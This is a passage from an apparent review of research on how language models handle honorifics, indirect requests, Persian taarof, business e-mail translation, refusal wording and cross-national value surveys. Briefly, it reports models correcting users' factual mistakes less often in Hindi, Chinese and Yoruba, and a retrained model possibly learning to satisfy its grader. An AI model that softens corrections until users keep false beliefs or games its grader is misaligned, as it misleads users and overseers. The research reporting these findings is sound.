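Some of these comparisons rest on few articles, since the Hindi set had only 83 infamous subjects and 66 subjects under 18. The gender gap rests on thousands of articles, but the study did not account for profession or social class. If women with Hindi articles more often belong to professions where writers refer to people casually, profession would explain part of the gap.

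The automatic coding is less reliable for Bengali than for Hindi. On 100 articles in each language, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with native speakers was 0.78 for Hindi and 0.47 for Bengali. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.97 for Hindi and 0.89 for Bengali. In Bengali, GPT-4o mostly erred by missing honorifics, which it did in about 15% of the articles that had them. The true Bengali rate is therefore probably higher than 86.6%, and the difference from Hindi is probably real.

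The Bengali odds ratios are much less reliable. The published error rates imply that about half or more of the checked articles that GPT-4o labelled as lacking honorifics actually had them. Spelling may be part of the cause, since the honorific and ordinary words for "his" or "her" differ by a single mark and, according to the annotation guidelines, writers use the two interchangeably.

### How six models differed from Wikipedia

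Mukherjee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, four smaller general-purpose models and Krutrim-2, an Indian model. All six now have successors. Each model received a name and a description based on the coded features, and wrote a paragraph directly in Hindi or Bengali. In a separate task it wrote the paragraph in English and translated its own text. GPT-4o again labelled the results, which gives the share of paragraphs with honorifics:

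| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 56% | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 38% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma 7B | 73% | 50% | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 29% | 76% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 64% | 99% | 63% |
| Krutrim-2 | 71% | 35% | 97% | 53% |

Translating from English instead of writing directly lowered the rate of honorific use in ten of the twelve comparisons, often by a lot. This is the most convincing result because it compares each model with itself. The rate probably fell because the English draft had no honorifics to carry over and the models did not add them. The rate also depended on whether the subject seemed real. GPT-4o's rate in Hindi rose from 61% to 81% when it wrote about an invented character with a made-up name.

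The models' departure from Wikipedia is harder to judge because the paper describes its test set as 1,000 balanced subjects in one place and as the 10,000 from Wikipedia in another. About 97% of the Wikipedia subjects were famous, meaning widely admired. If the test set contained a larger share of infamous people, a model that followed Wikipedia's usage perfectly would still use honorifics at a lower overall rate than Wikipedia does.

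The models' use of honorifics also differed in part from Wikipedia's. When they wrote directly in Hindi about named subjects, all six used honorifics more for famous people than for infamous ones. But Gemma, Mistral and Qwen favoured men, while GPT-4o, Llama and Krutrim-2 favoured women. In translations into Hindi, five of the six favoured foreigners over Indians, the reverse of the Wikipedia pattern. Knowing the bias in one source of training data is therefore not enough to predict a model's bias.

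### Korean, Javanese and Japanese

The same method would not work for every language. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at 100 articles each in Japanese and Korean, found mostly neutral forms, and left both languages out. Other researchers have tested honorifics in these languages with instructions, textbook sentences and invented scenes.

*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Korean-language assistants for use in cars. The test used three common speech levels, which differ in how a sentence ends. The verb "go" is *ga* among close friends, *gayo* in everyday polite speech and *gamnida* in formal speech. The researchers told 11 models which level to use and failed any answer with even one sentence in another level.

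| | Close friends | Everyday polite | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 87% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 83% | 49% |

The models often confused the two polite levels. LLM judges also confused them, and agreed with human labels only 69% of the time. The researchers raised agreement to 94% by adding a simple check of the sentence endings. A study that relied on an LLM judge alone could have missed many of the mistakes. The researchers also chose the level themselves, so the test didn't measure whether a model would choose a suitable one for a particular driver, which an assistant has to do.

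Much of the difference between politeness levels in Javanese is in vocabulary. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 4,024 sentences at four levels, taken from a dictionary and etiquette books. In a sentence about a woman eating, the verb is *mangan* at the most informal level, called Ngoko, and *dhahar* at the most refined, called Krama Alus. GPT-4o named the level of a sentence correctly 54% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%. A small model trained on part of the collection reached 96%, and a program that only looked words up in a dictionary reached 88%. The words alone are therefore usually enough to identify the level, but the general-purpose models had not learned to use them.

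Farhansyah and colleagues also asked models to write 160 short conversations between people of specified status. For example, a student speaking to a teacher should use Krama Alus, while the teacher may answer in Ngoko, the unequal pattern that Brown and Gilman attribute to power. Without hints about usage, the models chose the expected level for 41% to 49% of the opening lines and 55% to 60% of the replies. They tended to default to Ngoko, which the researchers explain by its dominance in existing Javanese text.

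The expected answers were based on textbook Javanese. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) reports that not every Javanese speaker understands the polite forms and that the number who can use them is falling. A model that matched every expected answer could therefore still use forms that a young user in Surabaya doesn't understand.

J-PragEval, a Japanese test that Braun (2026) introduced in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, has four tasks:

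1. Choose a verb form with the right level of respect.
2. Work out who an omitted subject refers to.
3. Choose between verbs such as *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but differ in whose side the speaker takes.
4. Choose an indirect refusal over a blunt one.

Braun wrote all 56 items for each task himself, using standard reference works, and independent native speakers have not yet annotated them. The items therefore reflect his view of good Japanese rather than how people use the language.

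Each item pairs two scenarios, and the test checks which of two continuations the model assigns a higher probability in each. Braun ran the test only on TinySwallow-1.5B, a very small Japanese model. On the honorific items, the model's preference changed with the scenario 93% of the time, but it favored the correct continuation in only 55% of one set of scenarios and 34% of the other. The social situation evidently affected the model's predictions, but often in the wrong way.

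Even that reading is uncertain, because the figures conflict. If the right answer changes with the scenario, a model that switched its preference on 52 of 56 items could get at most four more answers right in one set than in the other, but the reported difference is twelve. Braun also considers the refusal items faulty, partly because the indirect answers are much longer than the direct ones.

### What a corpus can establish

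A corpus shows what writers do in one kind of text. This is evidence of what Cialdini and colleagues call a descriptive norm, but readers may think that writers ought to do something else. Mukherjee and colleagues began to examine this by asking their annotators which forms they would use themselves in an article for a general audience. Across 100 articles per language, the annotators chose honorifics 81% of the time in Hindi and 91% in Bengali, slightly more often than Wikipedia's writers did. The two annotators for each language disagreed fairly often (kappas of 0.75 and 0.60). Two language specialists cannot represent hundreds of millions of readers, but their disagreement suggests that some subjects have no single correct form.

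The honorifics a model learns also depend on the kind of text it is trained on. A model trained on Hindi newspapers would learn to use honorifics for nearly everyone, while one trained on text written by angry cricket fans would learn a quite different pattern, though both patterns are real Hindi usage.

### Whether to copy a biased convention

A model that matched Hindi Wikipedia exactly would use honorifics less often for women than for men. The main argument for matching usage anyway is that honorifics mean something only because writers sometimes withhold them. A Hindi article that used them for Reginald Dyer, who ordered the Amritsar massacre, would read as a tribute. A user who asks for natural Hindi also wants what other Hindi speakers would write, and a foreign developer is poorly placed to decide whom Hindi speakers should respect. In translation, changing the forms can falsify the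 text, for example by hiding that a character in a novel speaks of his wife without respect.

One argument for correcting the gap is that a model can treat men and women alike and still follow the convention of using *hain* to mark respect. Hindi readers would hardly find this strange, since about two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles on women already use honorifics and newspapers use them almost everywhere. Copying the gap could also make it last longer, if people publish the model's text and developers train later models on it.

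The case for correction is stronger when an assistant writes in its own voice, as in a biography or an answer to a question, because no user has asked it to show women less respect and showing equal respect takes little effort. When it translates or drafts a message for someone, the choice of honorifics belongs to the original author or the user, so the assistant should preserve that choice or ask.

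Equal overall rates of honorific use would be a poor target for correction, because few people would want a model to show as much respect for the infamous as for the famous, and part of the gender gap may come from professions that the study did not record. Developers could instead give a model two descriptions that differ only in the subject's gender and compare the honorific forms it uses. The same test would work with descriptions that differ only in whether the subject is a foreigner, although Hindi speakers may disagree more about whether that difference needs correcting.

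## Role-play tests of indirectness and ritual politeness

A reply can use honorifics correctly and still be a mistake, for example if it accepts an offer that the speaker made only out of courtesy. To test whether language models make such mistakes, researchers describe a situation, assign the model a role in it and ask what it would say. Most of these role-play tests draw on politeness theory, which explains why people often avoid saying directly what they want.

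### Face and the weight of a request

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the standard theory of politeness in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). It starts from face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Many ordinary acts threaten both. Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) that a refusal, for example, rejects what the other person hoped for and gets in the way of what they planned to do.

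Suppose an employee needs someone to check a report by tomorrow. Brown and Levinson describe five options, from the most direct to the least:

1. Ask baldly: "Check this report by tomorrow."
2. Use positive politeness, which builds rapport: "You're brilliant at spotting mistakes. Have a look at this?"
3. Use negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "I'm sorry to trouble you, but might you have time to look at this?"
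4. Hint: "I'm worried there are still mistakes in this report."
5. Don't ask.

The heavier the act, the further down the list a speaker should go. Its weight is a sum, W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in their culture. With invented scores from 1 to 5, the same request has very different weights in two settings:

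| Person asked | Distance | Power | Imposition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close colleague of the same rank | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A director whom the employee has met twice | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

The employee might ask the colleague without softening the request but would probably apologise to the director first. The theory gives no exact thresholds. It allows for cultural differences through the scores. In a firm where staff treat directors almost as equals, for example, power might be 2 and the weight 9.

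The strategies can be hard to tell apart. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used DeepSeek Flash to rewrite 13 remarks from a deduction game in each of the first four strategies. When researchers labelled the results, they disagreed four times about whether a remark showed positive or negative politeness, and another four times about whether it was a hint.

Models also tend to use different politeness strategies from people. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) to comment on performances such as a piano recital. The models relied heavily on negative politeness, even where people favoured building rapport. Yet when other people compared the comments, they preferred the models' 66% of the time. Models' comments can therefore differ from what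 people usually write without being worse, although these judges had not given the performances themselves, so the comments could not hurt their feelings.

### Rank and the three levels of directness

In Brown and Levinson's theory, politeness makes up for a threat to someone's face. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises an objection from research on Japanese and Korean, where deference depends on rank, status and age rather than on avoiding imposition. A direct demand can be polite in these languages if it has the right honorifics.

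Under the formula, asking a close friend for a large loan might score 1 for distance, 1 for power and 5 for imposition, while asking an elderly stranger for the time might score 4, 2 and 1. Both add up to 7, so the theory predicts equal politeness. But a Korean speaker would use polite verb endings with the stranger and could use familiar ones with the friend, however large the loan.

The formula already counts rank as power, but this only partly answers the objection, because a Korean employee also uses a polite ending to tell a director that it is raining. That remark threatens nobody's face, so the formula can't explain the polite ending. The theory may still explain how people soften requests in Korean, but it needs a separate account of the respect they owe regardless of what they are saying.

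To compare requests across languages, many researchers use three levels of directness from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper described in 1989:

| Level | Example | What the listener has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the window." | Nothing |
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | That this is a request and not a question about ability |
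| Non-conventionally indirect | "The air feels stuffy." | That the speaker wants something, and what it is |

Kim and colleagues tested eight models on 102 indirect requests in English or Korean, each with a picture of the scene and four possible interpretations. Gemini 3 chose the correct interpretation 93% of the time in English and 88% in Korean, while GPT-5.2 did so 82% and 78% of the time. The eight models' average accuracy was 80% in English and 77% in Korean for conventionally indirect requests, but fell to 45% and 50% for the vaguest hints.

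Kim and colleagues attribute the lower Korean scores to the language's greater reliance on social and cultural context. However, the Korean and English tests used different items, and the averages imply that a smaller share of the Korean items were easy. On the vaguest hints, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 together scored slightly higher in Korean (75%) than in English (70%). The pictures also mattered less than the researchers intended. When they paired each request with the wrong picture, Gemini 3 still chose correctly about 80% of the time in both languages, so the words and answer options must often have been enough to identify the meaning.

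### Taarof and how TaarofBench tests it

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, describe its best-known pattern, in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. Taarof also covers who goes through a door first, how to receive a compliment and who pays the bill.

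In September 2025, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues published *We Politely Insist*, which introduced a test of taarof called TaarofBench. Their leading example takes place in a taxi:

| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | A taxi in Iran |
| User's role | Driver |
| Model's role | Passenger |
| Context | The ride has just ended |
| User's words | "Be my guest this time." |
| Expected response | Insist on paying |

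When a driver offers a free ride as a ritual courtesy, a passenger who says a warm thank you and leaves has taken the offer literally and failed to pay, even though the response is polite by the standards of many countries.

To build the test, Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources, including the Cultural Atlas. They wrote 100 scenarios, and GPT-4 produced two variants of each by changing superficial details. This accounts for only 300 of the 450 scenarios in the finished test. Five native Persian speakers reviewed all 450.

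About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be a mistake. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive should not decline the traditional tea that an employee has brought to share with everyone. A model that has learned only that Iranians refuse offers will get the tea scenario wrong.

GPT-4 also marked the answers. It was given the scenario, the model's reply and the expected response, and decided whether the reply met the expectation. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50. Because GPT-4 compared replies with expected responses, the scores depend mainly on whether the researchers chose the right expectations.

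### How people and models scored

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 non-Iranians.

| | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios that do not |
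|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who knew little about Iran. The models did worst on requests and compliments and best on gifts, perhaps because other cultures also expect people to refuse a gift at first. Each group had only 11 people, so the human scores are approximate, but the gap between native speakers and non-Iranians is too large to be due to the small sample size.

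Scores for the whole test are much less informative. DeepSeek V3 had the highest, at 56.2%. A model that always performed taarof, and did so perfectly when it was needed, would score about 70%, even though it would insult the employee in the tea example.

All five models now have successors, which seem to have no published TaarofBench scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, still relies on the 2025 result and describes it as a finding about frontier models. Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small models even in 2025, so the result is poor evidence of what a leading assistant can do in late 2026.

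Sakhaeirad and colleagues provide newer evidence, but also only for small models. Their test of Persian customs pairs scenes in which someone follows a custom with scenes in which someone breaks it. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of the correct scenes but rejected only 31% of the violations, so it apparently tends to approve of behaviour in a Persian setting whether or not it follows custom. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the correct scenes and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Persian, accepted 91% of the correct scenes but rejected only 30% of the violations. The extra Persian training therefore seems mainly to have made the model accept more scenes of both kinds.

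### Persian prompts and "polite" answers

In the main test, the scenarios were in English and mentioned Iran. When the researchers translated those that call for taarof into Persian, every model improved. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, DeepSeek V3 32, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 13 and Dorna 11. DeepSeek V3 reached 68.6%, higher than the heritage speakers' score. Removing "in Iran" from the English prompts hardly affected the three larger models, but it lowered Llama 3's score by almost 12 points.

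Sadr and colleagues conclude that the language itself is a strong cultural cue. That is plausible, but there may be a simpler reason. Persian has set phrases for taarof, such as *qabel nadare* (roughly, "it's not worthy of you"), which a driver or shopkeeper says when declining payment. If the translations used such phrases, they marked the offer as a ritual, which "Be my guest this time" does not. Either way, the Persian scores better indicate how the models would serve most users in Iran, while the English scores better indicate how they would serve a visitor.

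The prompt language affects other kinds of directness too. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), eight models answered 600 questions about relationships between people. When they wrote in one of 12 native languages instead of English, their advice shifted from confronting the other person towards redirecting the situation.

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's answers through Polite Guard, a program from Intel that rates how polite a text is. It labelled 84.5% of the answers polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required. In one scenario, a co-worker offers to share their lunch, and the model thanks them and says it would love some. The wording is polite, but the model should not have accepted at once, and a program that looks only at wording cannot detect that mistake. A developer who used such a program to check an assistant for the Iranian market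 would overestimate how ready it was.

The models also gave some correct answers for bad reasons. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the user's gender, GPT-4o gave the expected response 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, explaining that the man customarily covers the meal. Insisting was right, but the rule applies regardless of who offers, and nobody had told the model that it was playing a man.

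### Teaching a model taarof

The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3, using 345 scenarios for training and keeping 105 for testing. The table shows the share of test scenarios it got right:

| Method | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios that do not |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 79.5% | 70.4% |

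Putting 12 examples in the prompt raised the score where taarof was needed to 57.6%, almost as much as fine-tuning on good answers did. Llama 3 evidently contained more knowledge of taarof than its first answers showed. DPO, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought the score close to that of native speakers. The score where taarof was wrong also rose, though only from 17 to 19 correct answers out of 27, so DPO did not just make the model refuse everything.

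The retrained model's answers make the DPO result less impressive. In one test scenario, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn, and the model insists on paying because the friend is "a guest in our home". The answer counted as correct because the model insisted, although the reason it gave makes no sense at a cinema. GPT-4 had also written many of the training answers, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4 would accept. A good further test would check whether the retrained model now uses ritual politeness where it isn't expected, for example by refusing coffee from a Canadian boss.

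### Translating work e-mails into Japanese

Taarof changes what a person should do, but in many other situations the person has already decided what to do and only has to adapt the wording to the reader. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* tested this kind of situation in 2025 with five e-mails that American employees had written to an imagined supervisor. The employees requested a deadline extension, declined a work event outside office hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal.

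GPT-4.5 translated each e-mail into Japanese with three prompts. One was only a request for a translation. Another specified an American subordinate writing to a Japanese supervisor and a suitably respectful tone. The longest added rules of Japanese business etiquette. A researcher and a native speaker then analysed the wording, and 50 native speakers rated all 15 translations.

| Prompt | How the e-mail addresses the supervisor | Appropriateness (out of 7) | Willingness to comply (out of 7) |
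|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | First name with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Names the reader | Surname with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Adds etiquette rules | Surname with job title | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Explaining who would read the e-mail made it significantly more appropriate. Adding the etiquette rules did not significantly improve it further, so a user who knows nothing about Japanese etiquette can get most of the benefit by adding a sentence about the reader. But the improvements were small, and even the plain translations scored well.

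With the fuller prompts, GPT-4.5 made its apologies and thanks stronger and stopped thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing. With the etiquette rules, it also added self-criticism, such as blaming the sender for failing to check. The e-mails hardly became less direct, yet readers found them more appropriate, which fits the view that deference in Japanese depends more on showing respect for rank than on indirectness. This support is weak because the study had only five e-mails and several features changed at once.

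The study also did not test translation in the other direction, where mistakes could be more serious. In the paper's example, a Japanese employee answers "It is possible" when asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. The answer may signal doubt, but a literal English translation would sound like a yes.

Japanese readers also differ in which style they prefer. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), 86 Japanese participants compared a draft in a typically Japanese style, which leaves more unsaid, with one in a more explicit American style. About half found the Japanese style more natural and 19% preferred the American one. The rest found both equally natural or liked neither.

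### British and American readings of the same words

People can misread each other's politeness even when they speak the same language. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) studied how British and American readers, rather than language models, understand words such as "quite" and "very". In one scene, Amy thanks Lisa for some baking tips and tells her she has been very helpful, which could be sincere or just polite.

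The researchers ran three experiments with about 40 to 50 people each:

1. Readers judged how strongly a character felt from what the character said. "Quite" weakened a statement more for British readers than for Americans, and "very" strengthened it more.
2. New readers judged the same scenes, but a narrator described the tips as very helpful, so nobody had a reason to be polite. The difference over "very" disappeared, but the difference over "quite" remained.
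3. Other readers rated how polite each remark was. British and American ratings were highly correlated, but they differed for some words, including "quite".

The second experiment suggests that "quite" simply has a different meaning in the two countries. To check this, Machino and colleagues fitted a mathematical model in which a speaker chooses words by their usefulness:

usefulness = a × informativeness + b × kindness − cost

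Informativeness is how well the words convey what the speaker thinks, and cost is the effort of adding a word. The weights *a* and *b* set how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind. The researchers let different parts of the model vary between the countries and compared how well each version predicted the readers' judgements. The version that fitted best let every part differ, including word meanings. On a stricter measure, which penalises complicated models more heavily, the best version let only the meaning of "quite" differ. Removing kindness from the model made almost no difference.

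The failure of the kindness term may reflect how the researchers measured politeness more than politeness itself, as they acknowledge. Still, the study is a useful warning to anyone testing language models. If a British manager's "quite concerned" alarms an American colleague more than the manager intended, the cause may be different understandings of "quite" rather than different manners. An assistant could help by explaining the word, without any general theory about British reserve.

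### How models word their own refusals

An assistant also has to refuse requests itself. To study how assistants do this, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models declined 77% of the time. GPT-5.5 then labelled the reason given in each refusal and the features that soften or sharpen the refusal.

The refusals were blunt. In 90% of them the model explicitly said it would not do what the user asked, and none contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can". Most (70%) gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the act would cause, while 6% cited the model's own rules and 23% gave no reason. The share of refusals containing an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The models more often made up for a refusal by being useful. They offered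 help with something else in 55% of refusals and gave some in 39%.

People usually soften refusals, and Li and colleagues worry that unsoftened moral criticism may shame or provoke users. Their strongest example is that about 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm still presented the request as wrong. Another model response, to a request for advice on paralysing someone with a knife, suggested that the user see a mental health professional. This counted as empathy, although the user may well take it as an insult.

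The case against bluntness is weaker for most of the prompts. A hesitant answer to the question about the knife, for example, could suggest that asking again might work. The study did not ask users how they felt about the refusals. It covers only harmful requests, so it does not show whether a model would write a blunt e-mail declining a client's dinner invitation.

Unlike Li and colleagues' study, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared languages. It tested a related act, correcting a user's factual mistake. Four of its seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, explicitly contradicted users less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. When models pushed back in those three languages, they mostly did so only indirectly. This might suit local manners, but a user who misses the hint will go on believing something false.

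### What single turns and single answers leave out

Taarof takes several turns, but TaarofBench gives the model only one. Whether it is polite to accept an offer depends on when in the exchange it comes. A model that always declines will correctly refuse the first cup of tea, but the benchmark does not test whether it would accept the third. In another scenario, a host has already offered chocolate several times and says they won't take no for an answer, so the guest should now accept. Even there, the prompt summarises the earlier offers, so the model does not have to keep track of them itself.

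Scoring against one expected answer hides disagreement among Iranians. Native speakers departed from the expected answer in 18% of the scenarios that call for taarof. Some may have made mistakes, but others may have had in mind a friend with whom they would skip the ritual. In Zhong and Hachisuka's study of drafted replies, Chinese and Japanese readers' judgements agreed in only five of ten matched situations, so an answer that suits one group can easily be wrong for another. It would be fairer to collect many native speakers' answers to each scenario and give a model credit for any answer that a good number of them gave.

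Some of the expected answers would be bad advice. In one scenario, the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss suggests going out for sushi. The employee is expected not to mention dietary needs at first. A retrained version of Llama 3 failed because it replied that it would look for a sushi restaurant without seafood. A real employee with this allergy would be right to speak up, and an assistant should help them do it gracefully.

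Branco and colleagues object that TaarofBench covers only one narrow custom, when developers need to know how well a model fits a whole culture. That is a good reason not to treat its score as a measure of how well a model handles Iranian culture as a whole. But the narrow focus also made it possible to write detailed scenarios, test both people and models on them, and discover that polite wording can hide a serious mistake, a combination that is rare in broader tests.

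A more important limitation is that TaarofBench tests whether a model can play a part, not whether it can give advice. An assistant may have to tell a visitor to Tehran that a taxi driver who says "be my guest" is probably not offering a free ride, how long to keep insisting on paying, and what to do if the driver means it. A model that accepts the free ride when it plays the passenger might still explain the custom well to someone who asks.

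## Surveys of national values

A person who knows how to word a refusal must still decide whether to refuse, and that decision depends on how much they value duty, family or their own time. Researchers mainly use large surveys to compare such values between countries. They have also asked language models the survey questions to see whose values the answers resemble.

### How the surveys work

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and runs in waves of about five years. The European Values Study (EVS) is a separate programme with a similar purpose. For the 2017–2022 round, the two agreed on a core questionnaire, which the EVS used in Europe and the WVS in the rest of the world. Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face, usually at least 1,200 people per country. The Integrated Values Survey combines the answers to the shared questions from 156,658 respondents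 in 92 countries and territories. It contains fewer questions than either survey alone but covers more countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build training data for models.

These samples are much better than the mostly student samples of the Global Study of Everyday Norms, but translation is still a weakness. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, noticed that a WVS question about whether "having casual sex" is justifiable refers to frequently changing partners in German and to sex outside marriage in Arabic, so respondents in the two languages answered slightly different questions.

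Researchers condense the answers into dimensions, each of which combines several related questions. Three schemes are common in tests of language models:

| Scheme | Whose answers it uses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inglehart–Welzel | WVS and EVS respondents | Two dimensions: traditional or secular-rational values (how much religion, authority and family duty matter), and survival or self-expression values (whether people put security first, or tolerance and personal freedom) |
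| Hofstede | Originally employees of one international company | Six dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, drive for achievement, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence |
| GLOBE | Over 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies | Nine dimensions, including assertiveness, reward for performance, loyalty to family and group, and gender equality |

The name of a dimension can suggest something broader than its questions cover. Hofstede's questionnaire has 24 questions, four for each dimension, and many of them are about what makes a good job. GLOBE surveyed middle managers, so a model that matched its scores for India perfectly would resemble Indian middle managers, who may not think like Indian farmers.

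### From a questionnaire to a test

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a model's answers with those of people in each country, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. They recorded the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each option, then calculated its similarity to each country:

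similarity = 1 − √JSD

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of percentages are from their midpoint. If *p* is the model's probability for an option, *q* is the share of people who chose it and *m* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where Σ means adding up over all the options. The similarity is 1 if the percentages are identical and 0 if the model and the people have no answers in common. A country's score is its average over all the questions.

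One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35%. Treating the question as having just these two answers gives the following results:

| | United States | Turkey | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose a strong economy | 41.2% | 48.7% | 83.1% |
| Midpoint between people and model | 21.3% | 25.0% | 42.2% |
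| JSD | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Similarity to the model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The model resembles the Americans most, but not closely. On this question, Americans and Russians resemble each other more, with a similarity of 0.63 by the same measure, than the model resembles either. A model can therefore rank nearest to a country while giving answers that few people there would recognise as typical.

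Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of people in both Russia and the United States consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. Translating the questions into Russian, without naming the country, left its answers closer to American opinion than to Russian.

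*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found much the same default in five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. On ten WVS questions, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the researchers warned that the results might depend on the use of English prompts and on their wording.

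### Prompt language and country prompting

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested the effect of prompt language by asking ten models 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, each paired with one country. They queried the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, in late 2024 and April 2025. Some prompts, written in the local language, asked how "a human" would answer. Others, written in English or the local language, named the country, for example by asking how "an American person" would answer.

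The table shows how closely the models' scores rose and fell with people's scores from country to country, averaged over the ten models. The figures for these four Hofstede dimensions come from the study's 2025 preprint:

| Dimension | Local language only | Country named in English | Country named in local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | .36 | .78 | .59 |
| Indulgence | .02 | .66 | .35 |
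| Long-term orientation | .14 | .38 | .23 |
| Drive for achievement | −.07 | .37 | .06 |

Correlations across only 11 countries are imprecise, but the order is the same in every row. Naming the country worked better than using its language, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but those changes matched real differences between countries less closely. An assistant's answers in Hindi may therefore differ from its answers in English without being closer to Indian values.

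Even when the prompt named the country, the models' answers stayed biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from American, European and Chinese companies were similarly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Their answers also did not reproduce some of the deepest disagreements between countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, national averages had a spread of 0.59 relative to their mean, compared with 0.29 for the models' answers when the prompt named the country in English and 0.10 when only the language changed.

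Newer models can be harder to steer than older ones. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), whose title abbreviates "Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic", reports that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave answers close to those of Americans. Naming China in the prompt or writing it in Chinese did not bring their answers acceptably close to Chinese ones, although both methods worked with the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so a developer's nationality is evidently a poor guide to the values its models express.

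### English and Chinese prompts

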